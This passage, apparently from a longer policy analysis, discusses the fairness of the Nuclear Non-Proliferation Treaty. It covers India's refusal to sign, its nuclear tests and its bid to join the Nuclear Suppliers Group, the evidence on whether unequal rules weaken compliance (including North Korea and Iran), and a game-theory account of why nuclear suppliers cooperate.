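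In private, Indian officials were more calculating. By 11 April 1968, two months before the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty, the government had decided not to sign, and Husain wrote a note on how to present the refusal. He advised delegates not to propose amendments, since that might commit India to signing an improved text. He also advised them not to overplay the threat from China, because the nuclear powers might respond with security guarantees and the Indian public might demand a bomb. Husain thought the complaint about vertical proliferation was hard to sustain, but wanted India to keep making it to justify staying out. A committee of senior officials added that India should vote for stronger disarmament language and then say that it did not go far enough. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 states that abstained.

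These notes suggest that India would not have signed even a somewhat fairer treaty. It had a nuclear-armed rival next door that was staying out of the talks, and officials wanted to keep the option of matching it. The notes do not refute Trivedi's argument, since its merit does not depend on India's motives.

### One "peaceful" test and five more

After China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, Bhabha argued on the radio for an Indian deterrent. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri, a public opponent of nuclear weapons, accepted a compromise under which India would develop the capacity for a "peaceful nuclear explosive". India set one off in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), the agreement with Canada may have allowed such an explosion, but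 the American agreement did not. Four years before the test, the US State Department had told its embassy in India that developing a peaceful device was "tantamount to" developing a weapon. Husain had privately conceded in 1968 that the distinction was "scientifically untenable".

The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Weiss judges that decades of denial significantly slowed India's nuclear power program and hurt other high-technology industries. India still continued its weapons work using its own plants, although it did not test again for twenty-four years.

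On 11 and 13 May 1998, India's new coalition government, led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, carried out five underground nuclear tests. Pakistan conducted its own tests on 28 and 30 May. American law required President Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries and to oppose international loans to them. Japan suspended new aid. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the tests in resolution 1172. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them, urged them to join the NPT, and recalled that under the treaty neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The Council imposed no sanctions, but it encouraged governments to block exports that could help either country's weapons program.

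Within weeks Congress exempted credit for food exports from the U.S. sanctions, because American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. In September 2001 President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions, as the United States sought Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. India has kept to the testing moratorium it announced in 1998, but it has not joined the NPT or signed the 1996 test ban treaty.

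### Jaswant Singh's argument

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The case that Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, makes has six steps:

1. All countries' security interests are equal and legitimate, so there cannot be one standard of national security for some and a lower one for others.
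2. The nuclear powers evidently believe that deterrence works, since they insist on keeping their weapons. If it works in the West, it should work in India.
3. Most of the world already relies on nuclear deterrence, either its own or an ally's. Only Africa and southern Asia are left out.
4. India is in real danger. China attacked it in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan's nuclear program, and India sought international guarantees without success.
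5. The nuclear powers do not intend to disarm. The indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 made their arsenals permanently legitimate, and the test ban of 1996 would have closed off India's option.
6. India would prefer a world without nuclear weapons. Since that is not on offer, equal security requires India to have its own.

Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean the difference between countries that are protected by nuclear weapons and those that are not. Singh's map exaggerates that difference. It treats all of the Americas as protected by American nuclear weapons because their countries belong to the Organization of American States, yet Latin American governments had banned the weapons from their region by treaty. Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka are in the unprotected zone and joined the NPT anyway. If having no nuclear ally entitled a country to build a bomb, these three would be entitled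 to one too, but Singh does not propose that.

The point about deterrence is more effective, at least against governments that have the bomb. A British official who says that Britain needs nuclear weapons to be safe cannot easily tell India that they are useless. The official can still argue that every new arsenal adds to the risk of accident and war, and Singh offers little in reply beyond a promise that India will be responsible.

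Indians disputed how much danger the country was in. A critic of the tests wrote in Himal Southasian that India was militarily more secure than it had been a decade earlier, thanks to better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, and that the tests went against India's own doctrine, which called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". According to the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, the decision to test came from a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential and a public thirst for international recognition. Singh denied any electoral motive, arguing that one simple device would have satisfied voters. That may explain why there were five tests, but not why a new government held them within weeks of taking office.

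Singh is most persuasive about Pakistan. He accuses China of breaking the NPT by helping Pakistan's weapons program, and the United States of letting it happen. If he is right, India bore the consequences of a rule that the treaty's own members did not enforce. But this complaint implies that denial should be stricter, which fits poorly with his claim that the whole system is illegitimate.

The essay also describes the years between 1974 and 1998 as a period of restraint that brought India no measurable reward, only resentment at discrimination. This is partly right, since suppliers kept treating India as a proliferator whether or not it tested. But India preserved and developed its weapons option throughout, so it was restrained much more in testing than in developing the technology.

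Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, spent more than two years in talks with Singh after the tests. In a 2016 Brookings book chapter, Talbott traces India's decision to "long-festering differences" with the United States. Singh had written that India already met the basic obligation of the test ban and only had to sign it, but the talks did not lead India to do so.

### Race and empire

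Some scholars take the word "apartheid" more literally than the diplomats did. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found a widespread belief among American defense experts that nuclear weapons are more dangerous in poor countries' hands. *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (Gusterson 2006) shows that liberals and conservatives shared this belief. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, feared that "some miserable Third World country" would use the bomb out of desperation or incivility. Hans Bethe, a physicist widely admired for his work on disarmament, thought that "more responsible countries" needed nuclear weapons to deter such use.

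In an earlier article, Gusterson had examined the usual reasons for this belief: that such countries are too poor to afford the bomb, too close to their enemies for stable deterrence, and too immature technically or politically to look after it. Gusterson answered that the United States had many of the same problems, including poverty at home and a long record of accidents with its nuclear weapons.

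Shampa Biswas, a political scientist who wrote *Nuclear Desire* (2014), makes an argument about the system as a whole. In an interview with Jadaliyya, Biswas complains that scholars of nuclear security treat inequality as a side issue. Biswas also says that the Enlightenment ranked peoples and excluded Europe's colonial subjects, in reply to admirers of the NPT who have described it as a product of Enlightenment reason, and that writers on nuclear danger still tend to associate irrationality with countries outside the West. Biswas's example is Iran, which Western governments call a rogue state for seeking a capability that Israel, which never signed the NPT, has had for decades.

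Biswas is nevertheless wary of governments that make the charge. Biswas wants to abolish all nuclear weapons and opposes an Iranian bomb mainly because a weapons program would harm Iranians. Biswas thinks India used the apartheid argument to seek nuclear status for itself. A government that does this asks to join the privileged group and leaves the hierarchy in place. In an article written after the 1998 tests, Biswas added that the charge portrays the whole nation as a single victim of racism, which draws attention away from the people, above all Muslims, whom Hindu nationalists were excluding within India.

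This research explains a good deal about whose weapons frighten Western officials, but less about the treaty's origins. Weiss notes that the United States and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. The treaty also counts China, which was then very poor, among the five nuclear-weapon states. Frank Aiken's warning about unplanned wars applied to Sweden as much as to India.

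### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the treaty point out that nearly every country joined it by choice. After the South Asian tests, Thomas Graham, who had led the American campaign for the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, linked the extension to the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would be bad for international security (Graham and Shaw 1998). A country that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbors will too, which is worth having even if the United States and Russia never disarm. South Africa is an awkward case for India's charge of "nuclear apartheid" because its apartheid government secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and the democratic government that followed helped broker the 1995 extension.

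Some governments joined the treaty under pressure from allies they depended on, so joining was more voluntary for some states than for others. Even so, the near-universal membership is strong evidence that most non-nuclear states thought the treaty was better than no treaty.

Another reply is that the treaty acknowledged that five countries had nuclear weapons without endorsing their arsenals. All five had tested by 1967, and negotiators could not undo that by leaving them off a list. India might answer that its own arsenal has also been a fact since 1998. But moving the 1967 cutoff would encourage more countries to test by offering them legal recognition. That is a good reason to keep the date fixed, but it does not show that the five may keep their weapons forever. Their conduct, most recently at the 2026 review conference, has weakened the reply.

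The third objection is to the word "apartheid" itself. Black South Africans were born into an inferior legal status they could not leave, whereas a state can decline to join the NPT or withdraw from it, and India never joined. This objection holds for the treaty but not for export controls. In 1992 the NSG made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear facilities a condition of supply to every state except the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty. India could not opt out of that condition by staying outside the treaty.

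### How India obtained its exemption

The Bush administration wanted India as a counterweight to China. Hibbs reports that its future cabinet members were preparing to offer India nuclear cooperation before the administration took office in January 2001. American law and the NSG's 1992 rule, which Washington had proposed, both blocked such cooperation.

On 18 July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under safeguards, continue its testing moratorium and follow the NSG's export guidelines. The United States would change its law and persuade other suppliers to make an exception for India. In March 2006 India agreed to accept safeguards on 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. It kept the right to decide whether future reactors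 would be civilian.

Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the two governments settled the text of their cooperation agreement in the summer of 2007. The deal then nearly collapsed in India, where left-wing parties thought it tied the country too closely to the United States. They withdrew their support from the government, which survived a confidence vote in July 2008. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August.

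The NSG was the last large obstacle, because it decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, all firm supporters of disarmament, wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, but they accepted weaker terms under direct American pressure. India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test, and on 6 September 2008 the group agreed to let its members sell to India. Congress approved the cooperation agreement within a month.

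India accepted more inspections and tighter export controls but made few other new concessions. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. In 2010, Weiss proposed that India commit to ending both nuclear tests and plutonium production for weapons by a set date. Suppliers could have tried to obtain these commitments before they granted the exemption.

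The commercial results were also modest. India has since made nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states, and the exemption is fairly secure because revoking it would also take a consensus. But by late 2024, none of the 12 power plants that India had planned a decade earlier with American and French companies had materialized. Hibbs reports that officials in the supplying countries blamed India's accident liability rules more than its absence from the NPT.

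### A seat among the suppliers

India had denounced the NSG as an unjust cartel for three decades, but it asked to join once it had the exemption. Between 2016 and 2018, with American support, it entered the three other main supplier groups, none of which requires members to belong to the NPT. India hoped that membership in these groups would strengthen its case for joining the NSG, but an official from one NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" inside them.

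The NSG treats compliance with the NPT as one factor among several when it considers a new member, and it admitted France at the start, when France was outside the treaty. India applied in 2016, and Pakistan soon afterward. Members meeting in Seoul that June made no decision but agreed to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*.

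Accounts differ on who kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Express Tribune's *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016), a Pakistani report, says that 47 of the 48 members supported India before China led the opposition. CAPSS's *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, from an Indian air-power institute, also names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as obstacles. The second account is more plausible, because Hibbs found that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not want to admit India now, even though some of them officially support it. Because China objects openly, these suppliers do not have to state their own opposition.

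India is still seeking membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. During Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Bratislava in June 2026, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, though a promise from China would matter much more.

### Pakistan's complaint

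Pakistan's diplomats argue that the NSG should set criteria for trade and membership that apply equally to all states outside the NPT. India wants the group to judge it on its own record. China supports Pakistan's position and has made clear that it will not agree to admit India unless Pakistan also has a path to membership.

Pakistan now argues, as Trivedi did at Geneva and Jaswant Singh did later, that countries in the same position deserve the same rule. India replies that some countries can be trusted more than others, as the nuclear powers once told India. India can point to a relevant difference. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and no comparable network operated from India. Under a neutral test of export behavior, India might well have qualified for civilian trade while Pakistan had to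 wait.

But suppliers did not apply such a test in 2008. They changed the rule for India alone, at the request of its most powerful friend, so Pakistan could reasonably say that friendship had decided the matter. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, later tried to fix this by drafting criteria for all future applicants. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others suspected that the criteria favored India. China has made its own exception by continuing to sell power reactors to Pakistan despite the objections of many other suppliers, claiming that it agreed to the sales before the 1992 rule.

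Each applicant also has reason to fear the other's admission, because a new member could use the consensus rule to keep its rival out permanently. Members could require whichever country joins first to give up its vote on the other, but that would weaken the consensus rule on one of the most important decisions the group has faced. The NSG has made no membership decisions since 2018, and applications from Jordan and Namibia are also pending.

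## Whether unequal treaty rules weaken compliance

India rejected the NPT's double standard by staying outside the treaty. Nearly every other country joined, but the double standard may still weaken their cooperation. According to the linkage argument, when countries with nuclear weapons do not restrain themselves, other countries comply less with nonproliferation rules or do less to enforce them.

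The argument covers three outcomes. A country might seek its own bomb, leave the treaty, or do neither and still refuse to help with inspections, sanctions and export controls. These do not always occur together. Libya sought a bomb while a member of the treaty. Brazil gave up its weapons ambitions decades ago but has never signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

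In the Belfer Center's 2013 policy brief *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf describes two ways the conduct of nuclear states could encourage proliferation. It could directly push other states to build weapons, or it could make other governments unwilling to enforce the rules, which would make it easier for some third country to build them. Most critics reply that no such link exists, because other things drive proliferation. Some fear the reverse, that cuts to the American nuclear arsenal would make allies feel unprotected and lead them to seek their own bombs.

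### Seeking the bomb

If the NPT did not affect who seeks nuclear weapons, there would be little compliance for its inequality to weaken. Statistical studies disagree about whether it does. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

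All such studies have a problem with self-selection. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons join the treaty and would have kept the promise anyway, so a simple comparison of members with non-members makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched "country-years" (one country in one year) inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were very similar in their model. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

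Matching corrects only for what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intent. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle with data, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

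Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the effect of joining an unequal treaty. Every member in the sample was subject to the same unequal rules, so the study cannot show whether a fairer treaty would have worked better. The estimate does count against the strongest version of the linkage argument, that countries will not keep a promise the great powers have not made.

*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) tested the link more directly by comparing the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without them, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. It found no evidence of a relationship with any of these, and the result held under other measures of American nuclear weapons. Kroenig concludes that security,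 economics and politics explain these decisions and that the American arsenal explains little. An earlier overview by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) also found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

This is the best quantitative evidence against a direct link, but it is weaker than its long time span makes it seem. Every country faces the same American arsenal in any given year, so the study has only 67 yearly values of its main variable. Those values changed alongside much else, including the Cold War and the spread of nuclear technology. Only nine countries other than the United States have ever built a bomb, so there are few cases where an effect could appear. The American arsenal also never came close to zero, and a small or missing response to cuts in a very large stockpile is poor evidence of how countries would respond to actual disarmament.

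Knopf also objects that warhead numbers are the wrong measure. Non-nuclear states care more about whether the nuclear powers plan to keep their weapons indefinitely, which they judge by policies such as ratifying the nuclear test ban. In the 1990s the United States cut its stockpile sharply, but in 1999 its Senate rejected the test ban treaty. Many diplomats do not remember that decade as one of American restraint, although it would look like one if measured by warheads.

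The record of that decade is mixed. Scheinman (2021) contrasts successes such as the Additional Protocol and tighter export rules with the South Asian nuclear tests and A. Q. Khan's black-market sales. Both supporters and critics of the linkage argument can cite evidence from this record.

Countries also differ in ways that the treaty's inequality cannot explain. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, asks why "fence-sitters", countries undecided about the bomb, made different choices. Fear of attack does not fully explain these choices, because South Korea and Taiwan changed their nuclear policies during thirty years in which the threats they faced stayed much the same. Superpower protection does not fully explain them either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their nuclear options without it, while Pakistan, Israel, Iraq and North Korea continued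 to pursue theirs despite having superpower commitments of some kind.

Solingen focuses instead on governing coalitions. Those that want to open the economy to foreign trade and investment are more likely to accept nuclear limits, while inward-looking nationalist or radical religious coalitions are more likely to resist them. The article compares cases from South Asia, the Korean peninsula, the Middle East and South America. Such comparisons can show that a coalition changed before policy did, which a large dataset might miss, but having so few countries makes other causes hard to rule out. The theory also concerns willingness to join regional nuclear agreements more than the original decision to seek a bomb.

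The comparison is a problem for the linkage argument because the NPT divided its members in the same way throughout this period, so the division alone cannot explain why one fence-sitter gave up its option and another did not. The division may still have mattered in combination with domestic politics. A nationalist government can use a foreign double standard to justify a program it wants for other reasons, while a government seeking foreign investment may share the grievance but decide that acting on it would do too much damage.

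### Why North Korea left

North Korea is the only country to withdraw from the treaty, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* It joined in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to examine two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave. It blamed a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and accused the agency of taking Washington's side.

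North Korea suspended its 1993 decision to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. In its withdrawal statement, it called the IAEA a servant of the United States and denied any intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

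North Korea did complain about unequal treatment, but mainly about a biased inspectorate and a hostile superpower, and much less about the failure of the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The complaint is also a poor explanation for its noncompliance, because North Korea accused the inspectors of bias only after they had noticed its undeclared plutonium.

Security and regime survival explain North Korea's conduct better than unequal treaty rules do. The Soviet Union recognized South Korea in 1990 and China did so in 1992, leaving North Korea with less support from its allies against a much richer neighbor under American protection. North Korean officials later cited Iraq and Libya, whose rulers lost power after giving up their weapons programs, as reasons to keep the bomb.

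Security and inequality are hard to separate completely, because the country North Korea feared most was a nuclear power. Knopf makes the same point about India and China. If the United States had disarmed, North Korea would have had one less reason to want nuclear weapons. But it would still have faced stronger conventional forces, and a small arsenal might have been even more useful against a non-nuclear United States.

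### Iran inside the treaty

Iran has reduced its cooperation with inspectors in several stages without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted tight limits on its program and the other parties lifted sanctions. The timing of its later decisions helps show what it was responding to.

| Event | Iran's response |
|---|---|
| 2018: the United States abandons the deal | Begins expanding its program in 2019; stops applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 |
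| June 2025: Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Suspends cooperation with the IAEA, then allows inspections only at sites the attacks did not affect |
| September 2025: UN sanctions return | Says it will suspend a new inspection arrangement, but stays in the treaty |
| November 2025: the IAEA board demands full compliance | Calls the resolution illegal |
| Early 2026: Israel and the United States attack again | Lawmakers introduce a bill to leave the treaty |

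Iran has claimed throughout that access is unequal. It describes its nuclear program as a sovereign right under Article IV, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. After the November vote, its Foreign Ministry complained that the resolution violated the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

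Since the bombing, Iranian officials have also complained that the rules did not protect their country. In October 2025, Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that the IAEA should have condemned the attacks and had failed to guarantee the security of Iran's nuclear data, according to Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. By then inspectors had visited only twice since June. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, says the lessons for Tehran are that compliance does not guarantee security and that openness can expose facilities and staff to attack.

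Mousavian's argument is mostly about what Iran gained from membership. An equal treaty would have had the same defect if nobody protected inspected plants from bombing. The collapse of the 2015 deal fits the linkage argument better, since Iran dropped its limits after a nuclear-weapon state broke a promise. But that promise concerned sanctions, and Iran had lived with the NPT's inequality for decades.

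The attacks are a good explanation for the loss of access since June 2025, but a poor one for Iran's earlier breaches of its safeguards obligations. The IAEA board found Iran in breach the day before the first strikes, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations* reported. A wish to keep a weapons option open would fit both the breaches and the loss of access, although Iran denies wanting a weapon.

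Without access, inspectors can no longer check Iran's enriched uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA did not know the location or condition of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to a briefing by VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research center. CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* estimates that Iran's 60% material is enough for roughly twelve weapons. The 2026 attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the same analysis warns that his successor may have a different nuclear strategy.

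Iran's government has so far resisted calls to leave the treaty. President Masoud Pezeshkian ruled out withdrawal in September 2025 despite the return of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The government's position was less firm by March 2026. Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei repeated that Iran did not seek nuclear weapons but called membership "a matter of genuine discussion" among the public and in parliament, according to the association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.

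In September, Iranian lawmakers renewed their push to leave the treaty. Many argued that staying would "bring nothing but losses", according to John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that higher officials had given instructions not to leave. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian news report, adds that he thinks Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating an exit could be damaging. In mid-November, Iran was still a member and parliament was still debating withdrawal. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Qashqavi, a senior lawmaker, questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks.

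Ardestani's reasoning is strategic and has little to do with fairness. An analyst named Modarres made a similar point to the German broadcaster DW, saying that by staying in the treaty while limiting inspections, Iran keeps others unsure of its abilities and intentions, whereas leaving would amount to announcing them. Counting withdrawals is therefore a poor way to measure compliance, because a country can withhold much of what inspectors need to know and still be counted as a member.

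### Helping to enforce the rules

The linkage argument is more plausible for the third outcome, because refusing to help is a much smaller step than building a bomb or leaving the treaty. In *Nuclear Collisions* (Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues), a collection from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Steven Miller begins by asking why many non-nuclear states resist stronger inspections and export controls when most of them presumably want fewer nuclear weapons in the world.

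Miller thinks this is because they resent the treaty's double standards and regard each new limit as another burden on their side alone, so they do not see the treaty as a neutral public good. A Brazilian expert he quotes calls the regime a "politically driven tool" of the United States. Miller thinks such views have led to resistance to reform and enough sympathy for Iran to exasperate Washington.

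His evidence is the diplomatic record, which shows what governments say better than it shows why they act. When Brazil declines wider inspections, it has a grievance about unequal rules, but it also enriches uranium and has commercial secrets to protect. Governments could also refuse because of ordinary rivalries or the expense of new controls. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need cases where a government had nothing material to lose by cooperating and still refused.

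Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorts the possible causes into five groups:

- security calculations;
- the treaty's institutions and the bargaining around them;
- norms about nuclear weapons;
- domestic politics;
- the psychology of individual leaders.

Knopf thinks norms and psychology together provide the strongest reason to expect a link. Non-nuclear states face demands for new concessions while they believe the nuclear states have not honored the original bargain. People who feel cheated often react strongly, so a government might withhold help even though it does not want another state to get nuclear weapons.

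Knopf concludes that visible commitment to disarmament would strengthen nonproliferation, but only modestly. The article analyzes arguments and does not test them on data. Knopf also reasons that because the "no link" position cannot hold in every case, some link probably exists, but exceptions show only that a link is possible, and its size could still be close to zero. His separate work on security guarantees is more useful against the fear that cuts would unsettle allies. He found that allies tend to judge American protection by the quality of the relationship, defense cooperation and consultation more than by the size of the arsenal.

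New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* argues that withholding cooperation is self-defeating. More proliferation would endanger nearly everyone and make disarmament even less likely, so a sincere supporter of disarmament who threatens to withhold cooperation is playing "a lethal game of chicken with yourself". This is sound advice but a less reliable prediction, because people sometimes accept a loss to punish unfairness.

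Economists study that behavior with the ultimatum game, which *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019) brings into the debate over the treaty. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any amount, but in experiments many people reject low offers. The comparison makes Knopf's mechanism believable, but governments face different choices. Rejecting a low offer punishes the person who made it, while a country that refuses to help inspectors may harm its own neighbors more than it harms the United States.

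A survey experiment could test the idea more directly. Researchers could describe an NPT violation to people in several non-nuclear countries, tell a random half about a double standard, and ask everyone whether their government should support sanctions. No good experiment of this kind appears to exist. The nearest, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022), surveyed 1,219 people in the United States to test whether criticism from the US government, or cues about what their social groups thought, would turn them against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Because it studied persuasion inside a nuclear-weapon state, it offers little help in predicting how Egypt or Indonesia would treat a request for sanctions.

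The remaining evidence comes from votes and conferences. Tannenwald cites the political scientist Cecilia Albin, who judged that disputes over Article VI were the most important reason members could not agree on a final review declaration in 1995. Members still extended the treaty indefinitely at the same conference, so resentment over unequal obligations was enough to block the declaration but not to make them give up the treaty. At the 2026 conference, Iran was the more immediate obstacle to agreement.

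Support on the IAEA's board for enforcement against Iran hardly changed after the 2025 bombing, judging by a rough comparison of two votes. In June 2025, just before the attacks, 19 of the board's 35 members voted to find Iran in breach, three voted against and 11 abstained. A nuclear-weapon state and a country outside the treaty then bombed inspected facilities, and Iran complained loudly of a double standard. In November the board urged Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the result as 19 in favor, three against and 12 abstentions.

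The comparison is imperfect because the board's membership partly changed in September and the two resolutions contained different requests. The abstentions could as easily reflect caution or ties to Iran as a sense of unfairness. Still, the comparison does not show the large effect on enforcement that should have been visible if unequal treatment had one.

The November vote also shows that some of the most important opposition comes from countries that have nuclear weapons and so cannot be acting out of resentment at having been denied them. Only Niger joined China and Russia in voting against the resolution. China and Russia also reject the UN sanctions that returned in September 2025, which matter more than a board resolution because enforcing them means giving up trade.

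## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

A government that enforces nonproliferation rules often has to give up trade, and in nuclear exports a competitor may take the sale instead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exists to deal with that problem. Only five of its 48 member governments have nuclear weapons. The other 43 have forgone nuclear weapons and help deny them to others, although about two-thirds are American allies and so have some protection from the American nuclear arsenal.

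### Why the suppliers organized

The NPT allows its members to sell "especially designed or prepared" nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards, but does not define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, a committee of fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to agree on a definition and on terms of sale that would keep commercial competition fair. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the committee's own history. The committee's main product was the "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards. Committee members also send one another confidential reports each April on their sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

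The Zangger Committee still meets and has 39 members, but its mandate is to interpret a single paragraph of the NPT. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the NSG at that year's review conference, pointed out in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the paragraph does not cover technology, such as reactor design information, or any dual-use goods. The gap was bigger in the 1970s because France, a major exporter, had refused to join the NPT and wanted nothing to do with a committee tied to it.

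India's 1974 explosion made closing that gap urgent. No safeguards applied to India's reactor because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, traces the idea of a new suppliers' meeting to a conversation between Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff about ten weeks after the test. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and kept the list short to make agreement more likely.

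France and West Germany were meanwhile planning sales that worried Washington more than reactors did. French firms were to supply reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany had a deal to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Inspectors would have monitored these plants, but a buyer that later expelled the inspectors would already own the most difficult part of a weapons program.

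### How competition undermines refusal

A simple example shows why suppliers found it hard to refuse such sales on their own. Suppose there are two suppliers, A and B. Selling a plant earns the seller 8, but the buyer then builds a bomb, and both suppliers lose security worth 6. If both bid, each has an even chance of winning the contract, so each expects to earn 4 and lose 6.

| | B refuses | B bids |
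|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −6, B gets 2 |
| **A bids** | A gets 2, B gets −6 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B refuses, A does better by bidding, because it gets 2 instead of 0. If B bids, A still does better by bidding, because the buyer will get its bomb anyway and A might win the contract. B reasons the same way, so both bid and end up at −2, although both would have been at 0 if they had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The suppliers can escape it only with an agreement that each trusts the other to keep.

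A supplier outside the agreement can undo it. Suppose A and B refuse to sell the plant, but a third supplier, C, sells it. C gets 2, while A and B lose 6 each. If A and B bid too, each expects a third of 8, minus 6, or about −3.3. They still lose, but less than if they refuse, so they have a reason to abandon the agreement. The United States therefore needed France to take part.

Suppliers can also do better by attaching conditions to a sale than by refusing to sell. Suppose that safeguards cut the chance of a bomb to one in four, so that the expected cost of a sale falls from 6 to 1.5. If A and B both insist on safeguards and share the business, each expects 4 minus 1.5, or 2.5. A supplier that undercuts the other by selling without safeguards wins the whole contract but expects only 8 minus 6, or 2, so neither gains by undercutting as long as the other insists on safeguards. But if safeguards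 only halve the chance of a bomb, each supplier expects 4 minus 3, or 1, and does better by undercutting. With these numbers, the agreement is self-enforcing only if safeguards bring the risk below one in three. This helps explain why suppliers have found it easier to agree on reactors, which inspectors can monitor fairly well, than on enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### An unfinished group, 1975 to 1991

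The seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 and soon admitted eight more. They agreed fairly quickly on a list of goods and basic conditions of sale. A buyer's government had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to guard the material, and to ask permission before passing sensitive items on. Suppliers were to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

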